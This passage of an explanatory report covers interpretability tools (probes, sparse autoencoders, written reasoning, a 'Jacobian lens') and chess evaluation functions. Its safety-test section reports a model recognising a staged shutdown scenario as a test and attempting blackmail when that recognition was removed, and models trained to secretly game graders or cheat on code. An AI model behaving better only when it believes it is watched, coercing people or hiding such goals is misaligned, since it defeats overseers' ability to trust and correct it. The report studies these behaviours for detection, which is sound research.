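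Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two further changes. Software could hide the workings until the user asks for them, so that they don't distract from the facts of the case. It could also warn people when a case is unusual, as the red message did. The researchers knew which apartments were unusual because they had made them up, but a hospital would need a second model to identify unusual patients. That model would also make mistakes, and people soon start to ignore warnings that appear too often.

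Such a warning would be simple to build for some faults, though. The pneumonia model had no data for recorded heart rates between 40 and 120, so software could flag every patient in that range. The doctor wouldn't have to study the curve, because someone else would already have found the fault in it and written the warning.

### Whether professionals would do better

Most of this evidence comes from lay people doing short, low-stakes tasks. Participants in the apartment studies received a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, so they earned nothing extra for being careful. A doctor has far stronger reasons to look closely, and also knows the subject. Jacovi and Miller's condition for trusting visible reasoning is that the reader must know what sound reasoning looks like. A doctor meets that condition, but someone who has never bought an apartment in Manhattan may not.

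A doctor also has information that the predictor lacks. She can see that a patient looks much worse than an hour ago, and knowing that the score doesn't use appearance could help her judge when to overrule it. Psychologists call the classic case the broken leg problem. A formula may predict very well who will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person. The experiments gave people few chances to use a model's workings to spot such cases. In the apartment experiments, people with the two-fact model could see six extra facts, but those facts would have made little difference to the predictions.

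Other differences make it less safe to assume that professionals would be immune. Information overload comes from limited attention, and a doctor on a busy ward has less attention to spare than someone at home with a list of apartments. Expertise in models doesn't seem to be enough protection either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists overtrusted and misused two common interpretability tools, one of which displays additive models, the same form as the pneumonia model.

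Long-term use could change the results in either direction. Participants saw the apartment formula only once and had to learn it while they worked. A doctor who uses the same points score for a year no longer needs to read it each time, so the overload may disappear. She also finds out what happened to many of her patients, whereas participants learned no true prices after the practice round. But familiarity can also make people stop checking for mistakes.

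The trial with clinicians comes closest to real practice but is far too small to settle the question. The predictor was wrong about three of the ten photographs, so the 12 clinicians faced a wrong prediction only 36 times in total. They also lacked the patient's history and the better images they would expect in a clinic. Furby and colleagues suspect that specialists treat a predictor as a second opinion, while lay people rely on it when they are unsure. That is plausible, but the two trials can't confirm it because they used different tasks and predictors.

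A trial to measure overreliance among professionals would have to be much larger. Suppose doctors who see only a score follow half of the predictor's wrong predictions, and researchers want to know whether showing the workings cuts this to 40%. They would need about 390 wrong predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, by the usual formula for comparing two percentages. If the predictor is wrong in one case out of five, each group would need nearly 2,000 cases, and more if some doctors are consistently more trusting than others.

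## What can be read in large neural networks and how far it supports trust

The apartment formula and the blackjack concepts fit on a screen, so researchers could at least show people how those predictors worked. A large language model is also a predictor. It takes a text and returns a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and it writes by adding one token at a time. But nobody can show people how it works in the same way, because the calculation uses billions of learned weights. Reading ten billion weights at one per second, day and night, would take about 317 years.

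Reading a large language model's weights wouldn't help much, because almost all of them connect one unnamed number to another, whereas each weight in a points score belongs to a named fact, such as age. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, describes such models as grown rather than built, because developers set the conditions for training but don't design the result.

Researchers therefore mostly study the activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. For each token, a typical language model keeps a list of several thousand activations. Each layer reads the list and adds to its values, and the model uses the final values to score each possible next token.

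Amodei reports that researchers found some activations in image networks that each stood for one idea, including one for cars and one for wheels. In language models, most activations responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. He attributes this to superposition, which lets a network represent more ideas than it has activations.

Suppose a layer has two activations but must represent three ideas, France, chess and rain. Training could give each idea its own direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two. When only France is present, the reading along its direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, which the next layer can treat as absence. When France and rain are both present, each reads only 0.5, so the scheme works as long as the ideas rarely occur together. Each idea is represented by a direction, called a concept vector, and neither activation means anything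 by itself.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest way to find a concept vector. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model registers that a patient's message describes a dangerous dose of a drug. They write 2,000 messages, half of them about dangerous doses, run the model on each one and record the activations at one layer after the last word. They label every message "dangerous" or "safe". Then they fit a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as Epic's first sepsis model, with the activations as its inputs:

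probability of "dangerous" = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)))

The h's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The weights form a concept vector for danger. For example, with only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, the sum is 2.0 and the probability is 88%. Finally, the researchers test the probe on messages they didn't use to fit it.

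If the probe does well, the layer contains something that separates the dangerous messages from the safe ones, and a weighted sum can extract it. But the probe may be detecting something other than danger. If the dangerous messages contained larger numbers, for example, it may have learned to detect large numbers, much as the X-ray network learned to use the word "portable". The researchers can check this by testing the probe on a safe message with a large number, such as one about walking 8,000 steps, or on a dangerous message with a small number, such as one about a drug that is dangerous in tiny amounts.

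Even a probe for the right idea may pick up information that the model doesn't use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives this as a reason to call probes correlational. The model's activations might represent the danger even when it writes a cheerful reply. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers can remove the danger direction from the activations and let the model continue. If its reply loses a warning that it otherwise contains, the direction probably affects the reply, though removing it may also disturb other ideas that overlap with it.

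A probe can fail even when the network holds the information, which may be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Each probe also covers only the idea someone chose to label. Within those limits, probes take little computing power and often work. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internals of language models at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". A later section describes what researchers found with probes in the chess program AlphaZero.

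### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose the ideas in advance. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + a constant

Each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f is zero or a positive number that gives the feature's strength. The list may contain many times more features than there are activations. Researchers collect activations from a large amount of text and train the autoencoder to minimise:

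squared error of the rewritten activations + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

As in CORELS, λ sets the penalty for complexity. The penalty pushes most of the f's to zero, so that perhaps 50 features out of 100,000 are active for a given word. The resulting features are numbered but have no names. To name one, a person or another language model reads the passages where the feature is strongest and guesses what they have in common.

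Amodei says Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One represented hedging or hesitating, and another represented genres of music that express discontent. When researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This experiment is better evidence than a list of matching passages because it shows that the feature can change what the model writes.

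The feature names are still guesses. A feature that someone labelled "hesitation" after reading the twenty passages that activate it most strongly might also respond weakly to legal disclaimers. An auditor who saw it activate on a contract would then draw the wrong conclusion. The autoencoder also reproduces the original activations only approximately, and its features don't describe the part it leaves out. The list of features is incomplete too. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million features would cover at most 3% of them.

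Researchers have also traced how features affect one another. In an example Amodei describes, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Tracing a chain like this shows more of how the model calculates its answer than a list of features does. But when Amodei wrote, researchers had found only a few such chains, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

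### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read it without special tools. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this reasoning can affect the answer, because the model produces each new token from all the text so far, including the reasoning. If a model writes that the maximum daily dose is 4,000 mg and then compares the patient's 8,000 mg with it, that comparison can influence its advice. Researchers can test this by changing 4,000 to 10,000 in the reasoning and checking whether the advice changes.

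Even when researchers have shown that a model used a line of its written reasoning, there may be other steps that it didn't write down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case in which researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Claude wrote only the sentence, but the researchers found "nine" and, some layers later, "seven" in its activations.

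A model's account of its own method can also be wrong. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cite earlier work on addition, where the method a model described had little to do with how it had reached the sum. The model gave that explanation after answering, so the finding doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is equally unreliable. Nanda argues that a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down intermediate results because it can't do all the work internally. On this view, written reasoning is more informative for hard problems than for those a model can solve without it.

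The usefulness of written reasoning may also change from one model to the next. A 2025 paper with several co-authors from OpenAI called it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In its *Safety overview* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than the previous one.

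### Reading what a model doesn't write

Gurnee and colleagues found the silent "nine" and "seven" with a method they call the Jacobian lens. It gives every token in the model's vocabulary a direction in the activations, chosen so that strengthening the direction makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later. Apart from a rescaling step, the calculation is:

scores for all tokens = W × J × h

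Here h is the list of activations at one layer. J is a table of how much a small change in each of these activations changes each activation at the final layer, averaged over 1,000 texts. W is the table the model uses to turn final activations into a score for each word. Researchers read the words with the highest scores. The lens doesn't need labelled examples, as a probe does, and its directions are already named, unlike a sparse autoencoder's features.

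The top words can be steps in a calculation. When Claude completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the rest of the network used the replacement, and the answer changed from 8 to 6.

Another experiment shows how a correct reading can still mislead. Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector for each of many concepts by recording the activations as the model was about to respond to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a small part, made of a few lens directions and holding about 6 to 7% of the variance, and a large part holding the rest. Then they told the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When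 they replaced the small part with the one from another sport, the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the large part at the same strength had this effect in 5% of trials. A probe could therefore find the concept reliably in the large part, even though that part has little effect on what the model reports.

The large part is still useful, though. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" as the model read a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the lens can show which language the model will name without showing what determines the language it writes.

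### What the lens found in safety tests

In one staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. But while the model was still reading the emails, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that it had recognised the situation as a test. The researchers removed the directions for about 30 such words and repeated the runs. The model's written reasoning then called the situation a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

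This result strongly supports reading activations, because the good behaviour in the original runs had looked like evidence of safety. But the model still refused in 93% of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds. Removing directions is also a crude operation, and Nanda warns in his part of the external commentary that errors in the lens matter more when researchers use it to change a model than when they only read from it.

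In the same test, a reading could easily have raised a false alarm. Just before the model replied, the lens contained "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model considering coercion, but it never attempted blackmail in the unaltered runs. A list of words doesn't show whether the model is planning something, rejecting it or just noticing that the emails make it possible. The researchers acknowledge that the lens can't show how the model's ideas fit together.

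They also tried the lens on models that other researchers had deliberately given faults. One had learned to exploit known biases in the systems that graded it, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" kept appearing among the lens's top 25 words, even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared there for a version of the model without the hidden aim. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew the aim and counted the words that matched it. An auditor who didn't know it would have had to pick out "reward" and "bias" from a list that also included "chat" and "assistant".

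The other model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" on ordinary requests for code, but not on prompts unrelated to code, so an auditor who tested only everyday conversation would have missed these signs. The words had also appeared earlier, after the model had trained on documents about cheating but before it learned to cheat. They might have been an early warning or only a reflection of what the model had read.

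Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens is enough for monitoring. A harmful behavior that training has made automatic could bypass the part of the network that the lens reads, as writing Spanish did. An idea without a single-token name may not show up clearly. Some readings make no sense, and most readings from the first third of the layers are noise.

Nanda reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, which makes it less likely that the findings are specific to Claude. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses during an audit, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He says he wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation.

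### Whether a partial reading is enough

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in 2025 that developers can't rule out deception by watching how a model behaves, because a deceptive model would try to look honest. He compared it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He was hopeful that reading the network could get around this problem. It could also set limits on the mistakes a model might make, which would help in fields such as mortgage lending, where the law requires reasons for decisions.

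Amodei wants a kind of MRI scan for AI models that would very probably catch a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to deceive or seek power, or weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. As early evidence, he describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, but worried that powerful AI might arrive sooner.

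In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) explains why he no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The tools make errors, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their interpretations against. Proving that a network contains no deception is also much harder than finding some. He thinks people who rightly distrust tests of behaviour have not been critical enough of interpretability, which has equally serious problems. His main claim is about future systems far more capable than people, and he admits that forecasting research is "a highly questionable endeavour".

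Nanda still wants developers to read what they can from models, as one layer of defence among several. Suppose a test of behaviour misses 20% of dangerous models and a reading of the activations also misses 20%. Together they miss only 4% if their failures are independent, but still 20% if the same models fool both. An imperfect reading is therefore valuable when it catches models that the other checks miss. But Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Reaching that level would take five fully independent checks that each miss 20%.

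Other critics doubt that reading networks is worth the effort. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that other methods would probably work better for anything people want to do with interpretability, especially countering deception. Some evidence supports the general point. Orgad and colleagues, who defend the field, cite a benchmark in which ordinary prompting and further training often changed a model's behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods did.

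However, changing behaviour is a different task from finding a hidden fault, and the blackmail test is a good reply to the critics. The model's actions in the ordinary runs gave no warning, and the researchers learned more only by altering its activations. A critic could answer that a simpler method may do the same thing. Nanda himself suggests editing a model's written reasoning so that it seems to have concluded it isn't being tested. To settle the matter, researchers would have to try both methods on the same models and count the faults each finds.

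A commenter on Nanda's post suggests another reason to look inside commercial models. Companies train their models' replies to sound friendly and honest, so the internals may be a more faithful guide. This advantage could disappear if training changes the internals too. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens even when nobody interrupted. On one test, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and removing the directions for the new words raised it to 0.22.

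In that experiment, the readings and the behaviour improved together. But if a developer kept training a model until its readings looked clean, a clean reading would no longer be independent evidence that the model was safe.

### The assurance a three-rule list gives

The three-rule list for predicting re-arrest uses only sex, age and the number of prior offences. There are 2 × 83 × 5 = 830 possible cases if ages run from 18 to 100 and everyone with more than three priors is treated alike. A court clerk could write down the list's prediction for every case in a few days. If none of the 830 predictions depends on race, the list doesn't use race, because there are no other cases to check. The list's predictions are still wrong about a third of the time.

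Nobody can test a language model on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of just ten tokens, so researchers have to test a sample and generalise from it. If the 180 runs without blackmail are treated as a random sample, the true rate of blackmail could still be as high as about 1.7%, by the usual rule for zero events (3 ÷ 180). That limit applies only to situations like the six versions of the test that the researchers used, and it didn't hold once they had removed the signs that the model recognised a test.

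Reading a model's activations can improve on such a sample, but mainly by finding faults. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden fault, and a reading detects it in 60% of those models while raising a false alarm for 5% of the others. After an alarm, the chance that a model has the fault rises from 10% to 57%, high enough to justify holding the model back and investigating. Without an alarm, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. A hospital or a court might find that too high, and in practice it wouldn't know the figure. Researchers can measure how often a method detects faults they planted, but faults that arise by accident may be harder to find.

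Short formulas have done as well as long ones in decisions about bail or parole, so there is little reason to accept this weaker assurance there. Short formulas can't do some other work, such as summarising a patient's notes. People may still have good reason to rely on a language model for that work if they check its summaries against the notes, but mostly because of the checking. Partial readings of the model can help them decide where to check more carefully. The chess student needs less from a reading than the hospital does, because he can try out an idea on the board before he relies on it.

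## What a chess student can read in an evaluation function

A chess student in 1950 could have read a whole evaluation function in a couple of minutes. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories explained how a computer might play the game, and gave a formula as an illustration. With Δ for White's number minus Black's, it is:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

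K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, so ΔQ is +1 if White has a queen and Black has none. The next three letters are counts of weak pawns. Doubled pawns (D) stand on the same file, or column, so one blocks the other. A backward pawn (S) has fallen behind its neighbours and can't safely catch up, and an isolated pawn (I) has no pawn of its own colour on the files beside it. M is mobility, the number of legal moves. The dots stand for further terms that Shannon listed in an appendix, such as a bonus for a rook on an open file.

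Suppose the student is playing White and has won a pawn, but doing so left him with two more weak pawns than Black and eight fewer legal moves. Everything else is equal.

| Term | White minus Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns | +1 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Weak pawns | +2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Legal moves | −8 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Total | | | −0.8 |

From the total alone, the student would learn that Black is ahead by almost a pawn, which is puzzling when he can see that he has an extra one. The terms show him that the extra pawn does count in his favour, but that his weak pawns and lack of mobility outweigh it. They also show him that an extra pawn offsets two weak pawns or a deficit of ten legal moves. If he frees his pieces and makes up his deficit of eight legal moves, the position is level, and if he also gets rid of one weak pawn, he is half a pawn ahead. In another position with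 the same total, the pawns might be level and sound, and his only problem would be mobility.

A student can use this knowledge in a tournament, because he can count weak pawns without a computer. He could also compare two programs' formulas and see exactly where they differ. Shannon pointed out that changing the weights changes a program's style, so that high values on positional weaknesses produce a positional player.

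### What the weights leave out

The formula subtracts 0.5 for every isolated pawn, even a harmless one, and doesn't include the reasons for the penalty. A teacher would explain that an isolated pawn is weak because no other pawn can defend it, so pieces have to, and because an enemy piece can sit safely in front of it. A student who knows this can work out when an isolated pawn is harmless, for example when the opponent has nothing left to attack it with.

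Shannon also gave the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 only as a "rough estimate", and he thought that experiments should settle such values. He warned that the principles behind them are generalisations from many games, and that each probably has exceptions in particular positions.

He gave the familiar values of the pieces (nine for a queen, five for a rook and so on) on the condition of "other things being equal (!)" (his exclamation mark), which they seldom are in chess. For example, he noted that an exposed king is a weakness until the endgame, so the penalty should depend on which pieces are left. A plain sum of separate terms can't express that dependence, just as separate curves couldn't represent the two sedatives in the earlier section on readable predictors.

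Mobility has a similar problem. The formula subtracts 0.8 whether a player loses eight pointless retreats, which hardly matters, or eight attacking moves, which may lose him the game. *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950) makes the general point that skilled players use subtle and complex concepts, which a programmer has to reduce to their simplest form. The student therefore reads a simplified version of what a strong player means by an active position.

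Some readable functions don't have these faults. Shannon's paper includes one that teaches a student how to play Nim perfectly. In Nim, players take turns removing one or more matches from a single pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. To evaluate a position, write the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and count the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win.

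With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the binary numbers are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single 1, so the player to move can win. Taking two matches from the pile of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, with an even number of 1s in every column. Anyone who has read this rule can play perfectly, even without knowing why it works. Shannon thought chess would probably never have such an exact evaluation function, because its rules are too arbitrary and complicated.

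### When the answer lies in the search

An approximate evaluation function needs search, the part of the program that looks ahead. Shannon stressed that his formula works only in quiet positions. If White captures Black's queen in an exchange, the formula puts White nine points ahead until Black recaptures.

The program therefore plays out moves and replies on its internal board and evaluates the positions at the end. It assumes Black will always choose the reply that is worst for White. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves, and their worst outcomes are +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the first and reports +1.

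The number on the student's screen is the evaluation of a position that may be fifteen moves away, so he would have to read the terms for that later position. The position in front of him could have healthy pawns and active pieces and still score −3, because every line ends with the loss of a knight.

Sometimes the search explains a mistake to the student better than any evaluation term could. If the engine shows that his move allows a fork two moves later, that line is all he needs. The search helps much less when the engine rates one quiet move 0.3 higher than another and no single line accounts for the difference.

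Suppose a chess program uses Shannon's formula and can print every line it compares. Its explanation for a rook move might be that it compared 900,000 lines and this move led to the best score against the best replies. That explanation would be complete and faithful, but a student reading one line per second would need a little over ten days to finish and would learn hardly anything about rooks. The problem is worse with modern engines. Stockfish's developers say that version 18 of their free program, the strongest in the world, can search over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware.

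Chess masters choose moves differently from Shannon's program. Shannon describes an experiment in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud over a position. One master looked at only 16 lines and 44 positions. That was enough because masters know hundreds or thousands of typical situations, and when a position resembles one of them, they can focus on the moves worth calculating. Shannon compared his program to a beginner who has heard some of the principles and has "tremendous energy and accuracy for calculation" but no experience.

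He also noted that a person can grasp a general idea from one or two examples, whereas a computer needs an exact definition that spells out every exception. So a student may need well-chosen positions more than the formula, and a program can be fully transparent without providing any such positions.

### How Stockfish gave up its readable terms

For years Stockfish used a formula like Shannon's, but much larger. As Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains, experts wrote the terms by hand from chess concepts, and the developers tuned them in test games. On 6 August 2020 the developers added a small neural network that computes the score from basic facts about the position. They had trained it on millions of positions, each evaluated by a moderately deep search.

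In 60,000 fast games against the hand-written version, the network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, for a score of 63%, or an advantage of about 93 Elo points. In a second test of 40,000 games, with more time and eight processor threads, the advantage was 89 points. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, came out in September 2020 and was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor.

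Stockfish's developers kept the old evaluation unchanged for almost three years, then deleted it in July 2023. The commit message appears in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023). They had hoped to get ideas from the old code for new network inputs or search improvements, but they never did. The code made up roughly a quarter of the program and no longer mattered for its strength. Version 16.1, which the Chessprogramming wiki dates to February 2024, was the first release without it. Stockfish has kept improving since, and its developers measured a gain of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18.

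The hand-written evaluation was about 250 points weaker by the time it was deleted, according to a note on the two methods in Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*. With a gap that size, the stronger side should score about 81%. Part of the gap may exist because the developers had stopped improving the old terms. Even so, chess is a clear exception to Rudin's view that readable models seldom lose accuracy. She limits that view to tables with meaningful columns, so the exception is consistent with it.

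The same note says that the engine typically examines only about half as many positions per second with the network as without it. It plays much better anyway, so the gain must come from better judgement of each position. The network's weights therefore hold chess knowledge that the experts had failed to write down and that a student would like to have.

Students lost the pawn as a unit of measurement as well as the breakdown into terms. Since Stockfish 15.1, released in December 2022, a score of +1 has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent instead of an advantage of one pawn. That is a clear advantage, since strong engines draw so many of their games, but a student can't check it by counting anything on the board.

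Some users objected in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*. One, carldaman, complained that the network was a black box that gave "pure strength" and took away style. Another asked why the developers couldn't keep the old evaluation as an option, and a user called syzygy replied that it was a lot of code.

Anyone can still download version 16 and switch the network off. Even without the network, it is far stronger than any human player. The terms in its evaluation function may give a student useful hints, but they explain only that version's scores. A student who uses them to explain a score from version 19 has a post-hoc explanation and doesn't know where it is wrong. It is most likely to be wrong where the two versions disagree, and those are the positions where the student could learn something from the newer one.

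### Dividing a score among the pieces

Some researchers have tried to recover readable terms from the outside with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. In chess the "players" can be the pieces. Start with a board that has only the two kings and add the other pieces one at a time, noting how much each arrival changes the score. Then repeat this for every possible order. A piece's Shapley value is its average change:

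value of a piece = average over all orders of (score just after it arrives − score just before)

An evaluation function might score a position by White's probability of winning, counting a draw as half a win. If both sides have only their kings, the score is 0.5. Giving White either a bishop or a knight leaves the score at 0.5, because neither piece can force checkmate without the other. With both, White can force checkmate, so the score rises to 1.

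| Order | Change when the bishop arrives | Change when the knight arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop first | 0 | +0.5 |
| Knight first | +0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value (average) | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The values always add up to the full score, here 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. A simpler method, which removes each piece in turn and records the loss, would credit each of the two pieces with 0.5, which is twice what they contribute together. But because the values are averages, a student who reads 0.25 for each piece won't learn that neither is worth anything here without the other.

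In October 2025 Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, applied the method to Stockfish 17.1. He first converted the engine's score s, in hundredths of a pawn, into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.00368 × s))

On this scale, the scores of +0.2 and +1.4 for the two positions at the start of this report become 52% and 63%. He then removed different combinations of pieces, always keeping the kings, and gave Stockfish a tenth of a second to assess each altered board. Because Stockfish searches ahead every time, the values depend on that search as well as on its evaluation function.

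In one of Spinnato's examples, both sides have a rook, but the white rook contributes 0.56 towards White's chances and the black one only 0.32 towards Black's, because pawns hem in the black rook. In another, White's own pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour because it blocks checkmates that White could otherwise deliver, which a player might easily overlook. An earlier study by Pálsson and Björnsson, which Spinnato describes, divided Stockfish's score among concepts such as material and king safety instead of pieces, and compared the old evaluation with the network.

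The method has serious limits, most of which Spinnato acknowledges. It can't value a king, because no engine evaluates a board without one. In a famous game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, the best move was a quiet king move, and the values don't point to it. Many of the altered boards could never arise in a game. If Stockfish rejects one as illegal, even with the other side to move, the method enters 0.5.

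The number of boards also doubles with each added piece. Fourteen pieces besides the kings make 16,384 combinations, which take about five minutes per position, and Spinnato treats that as the practical limit. A game starts with 30 such pieces, which make over a billion combinations and would take more than three years at a tenth of a second each. So the method suits endgames and puzzles better than the crowded middlegames where students most often get confused.

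Its values are also specific to one engine. Spinnato compared Stockfish with Leela, another strong program, on a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Both rated White's position as better, but Stockfish valued one of White's rooks far more than Black's queen, while Leela valued the two about equally. A student can't tell which engine evaluated the position more accurately. Spinnato hopes that such displays will help people learn, but he hasn't tested this, and given the apartment experiments, we shouldn't assume that accurate numbers will be useful.

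### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

The other approach is to look inside the network. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It could have developed concepts that no person would recognise, which would have left little for a student to read.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested this in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) with the linear probes described in the previous section. They took a wide range of concepts that programmers had already defined for older engines, from whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to mobility and overall evaluations. They checked how well a probe could recover each concept from the activations at every layer and at many stages of training.

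They also ran the probes on the network's raw input for comparison. A weighted sum of the input can already count the pieces, so a probe that finds material in the network doesn't show that the network computed anything. For many concepts, though, the probes did better on the internal activations than on the input, so the network was computing something related to those concepts. A second training run gave very similar results.

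McGrath and colleagues then tried to predict AlphaZero's score from sets of human concepts. This gave them a weight for each concept, as in Shannon's formula, at each stage of training. Early on, the score depended mainly on material. King safety and mobility became important only much later.

A coach who used the order in which AlphaZero learns chess concepts as a syllabus would be reading too much into it, even though beginners also learn to count pieces first. An order that suits a network playing itself millions of times may not suit a person, and McGrath and colleagues found notable differences as well as similarities between AlphaZero's opening play and the history of human chess.

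The traditional vocabulary of chess describes something in a program far stronger than the people who developed that vocabulary, which is encouraging for students. Concepts such as king safety are worth learning, and a student can learn them from a book. But the reconstruction was incomplete. Some of the gap may come from crude definitions, since an engine's formula for king safety is itself a simplification. The rest may be knowledge that people don't have, which probes for named concepts can't reveal. The probes also don't show that AlphaZero uses a concept when it chooses a move, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. The next section describes an attempt to extract new concepts and teach them to grandmasters.

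### Whose evaluation a student needs

All these methods try to explain how good a position is with strong play on both sides. Shannon saw that a perfect version of that evaluation would be nearly useless to people, because it would have only three values, for won, drawn and lost positions. Between people, being a queen ahead is usually an easy win, but being one pawn ahead may be a very hard one, so Shannon preferred a function with a continuous range.

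The bishop and knight ending shows the same thing. An engine evaluates it as a certain win for White, but the winning method is difficult, and a student who has never studied it will probably fail to force checkmate before the game is declared a draw. For him, the position is for now worth little more than half a point. The engine's evaluation is still useful because it shows that he has something to learn, but it's a poor guide to whether he should aim for this ending in tomorrow's game.

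Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, built an evaluation for players like him. They took a version of Leela and trained it further on 256 million positions from games on the website Lichess, together with the players' ratings. The resulting model predicts which move a person with a given rating will make, and what result such a person will get from a position on average, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. For each possible move they calculated:

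gain = average result if the player makes this move and then continues as usual − average result if he chooses for himself

Suppose players at the student's level score 0.50 on average from some position. Stockfish's top move wins a piece but exposes the student's king, and players at that level who make it average 0.52 because they often get mated. A quieter move leads to a simple ending with an extra pawn, and players who make it average 0.64. The model recommends the quieter move because its gain is 0.14, compared with 0.02 for Stockfish's move, even though the quieter move is objectively worse.

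The team first tested this in simulation, on 100,000 positions at each of five ratings, with the model playing both sides after the recommended move. The human-centred choice beat Stockfish's by more than 2 percentage points for players rated 800, and by about 0.3 points for players rated 2400, who make fewer mistakes to plan around. When the helper could step in repeatedly, frequent help favoured Stockfish's moves, because a helper who will be there for the next move can recommend a more difficult plan. For players rated 800, the human-centred choice was better even when the helper made half of the moves, but for those rated 2400 it was better only when the helper made up to about one move in twenty.

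Then 20 players from local chess clubs each played 30 games against the model. Every game began from a set position with the first move already chosen. That move was Stockfish's choice in a third of the games and the human-centred choice in another third. The remaining games served as a baseline without help.

| Players' rating | Number of players | Human-centred move compared with Stockfish's move |
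|---|---|---|
| 800–1600 | 7 | Significantly better, by more than 35 percentage points |
| 1600–2000 | 6 | Significantly better |
| 2000–2400 | 7 | No difference |

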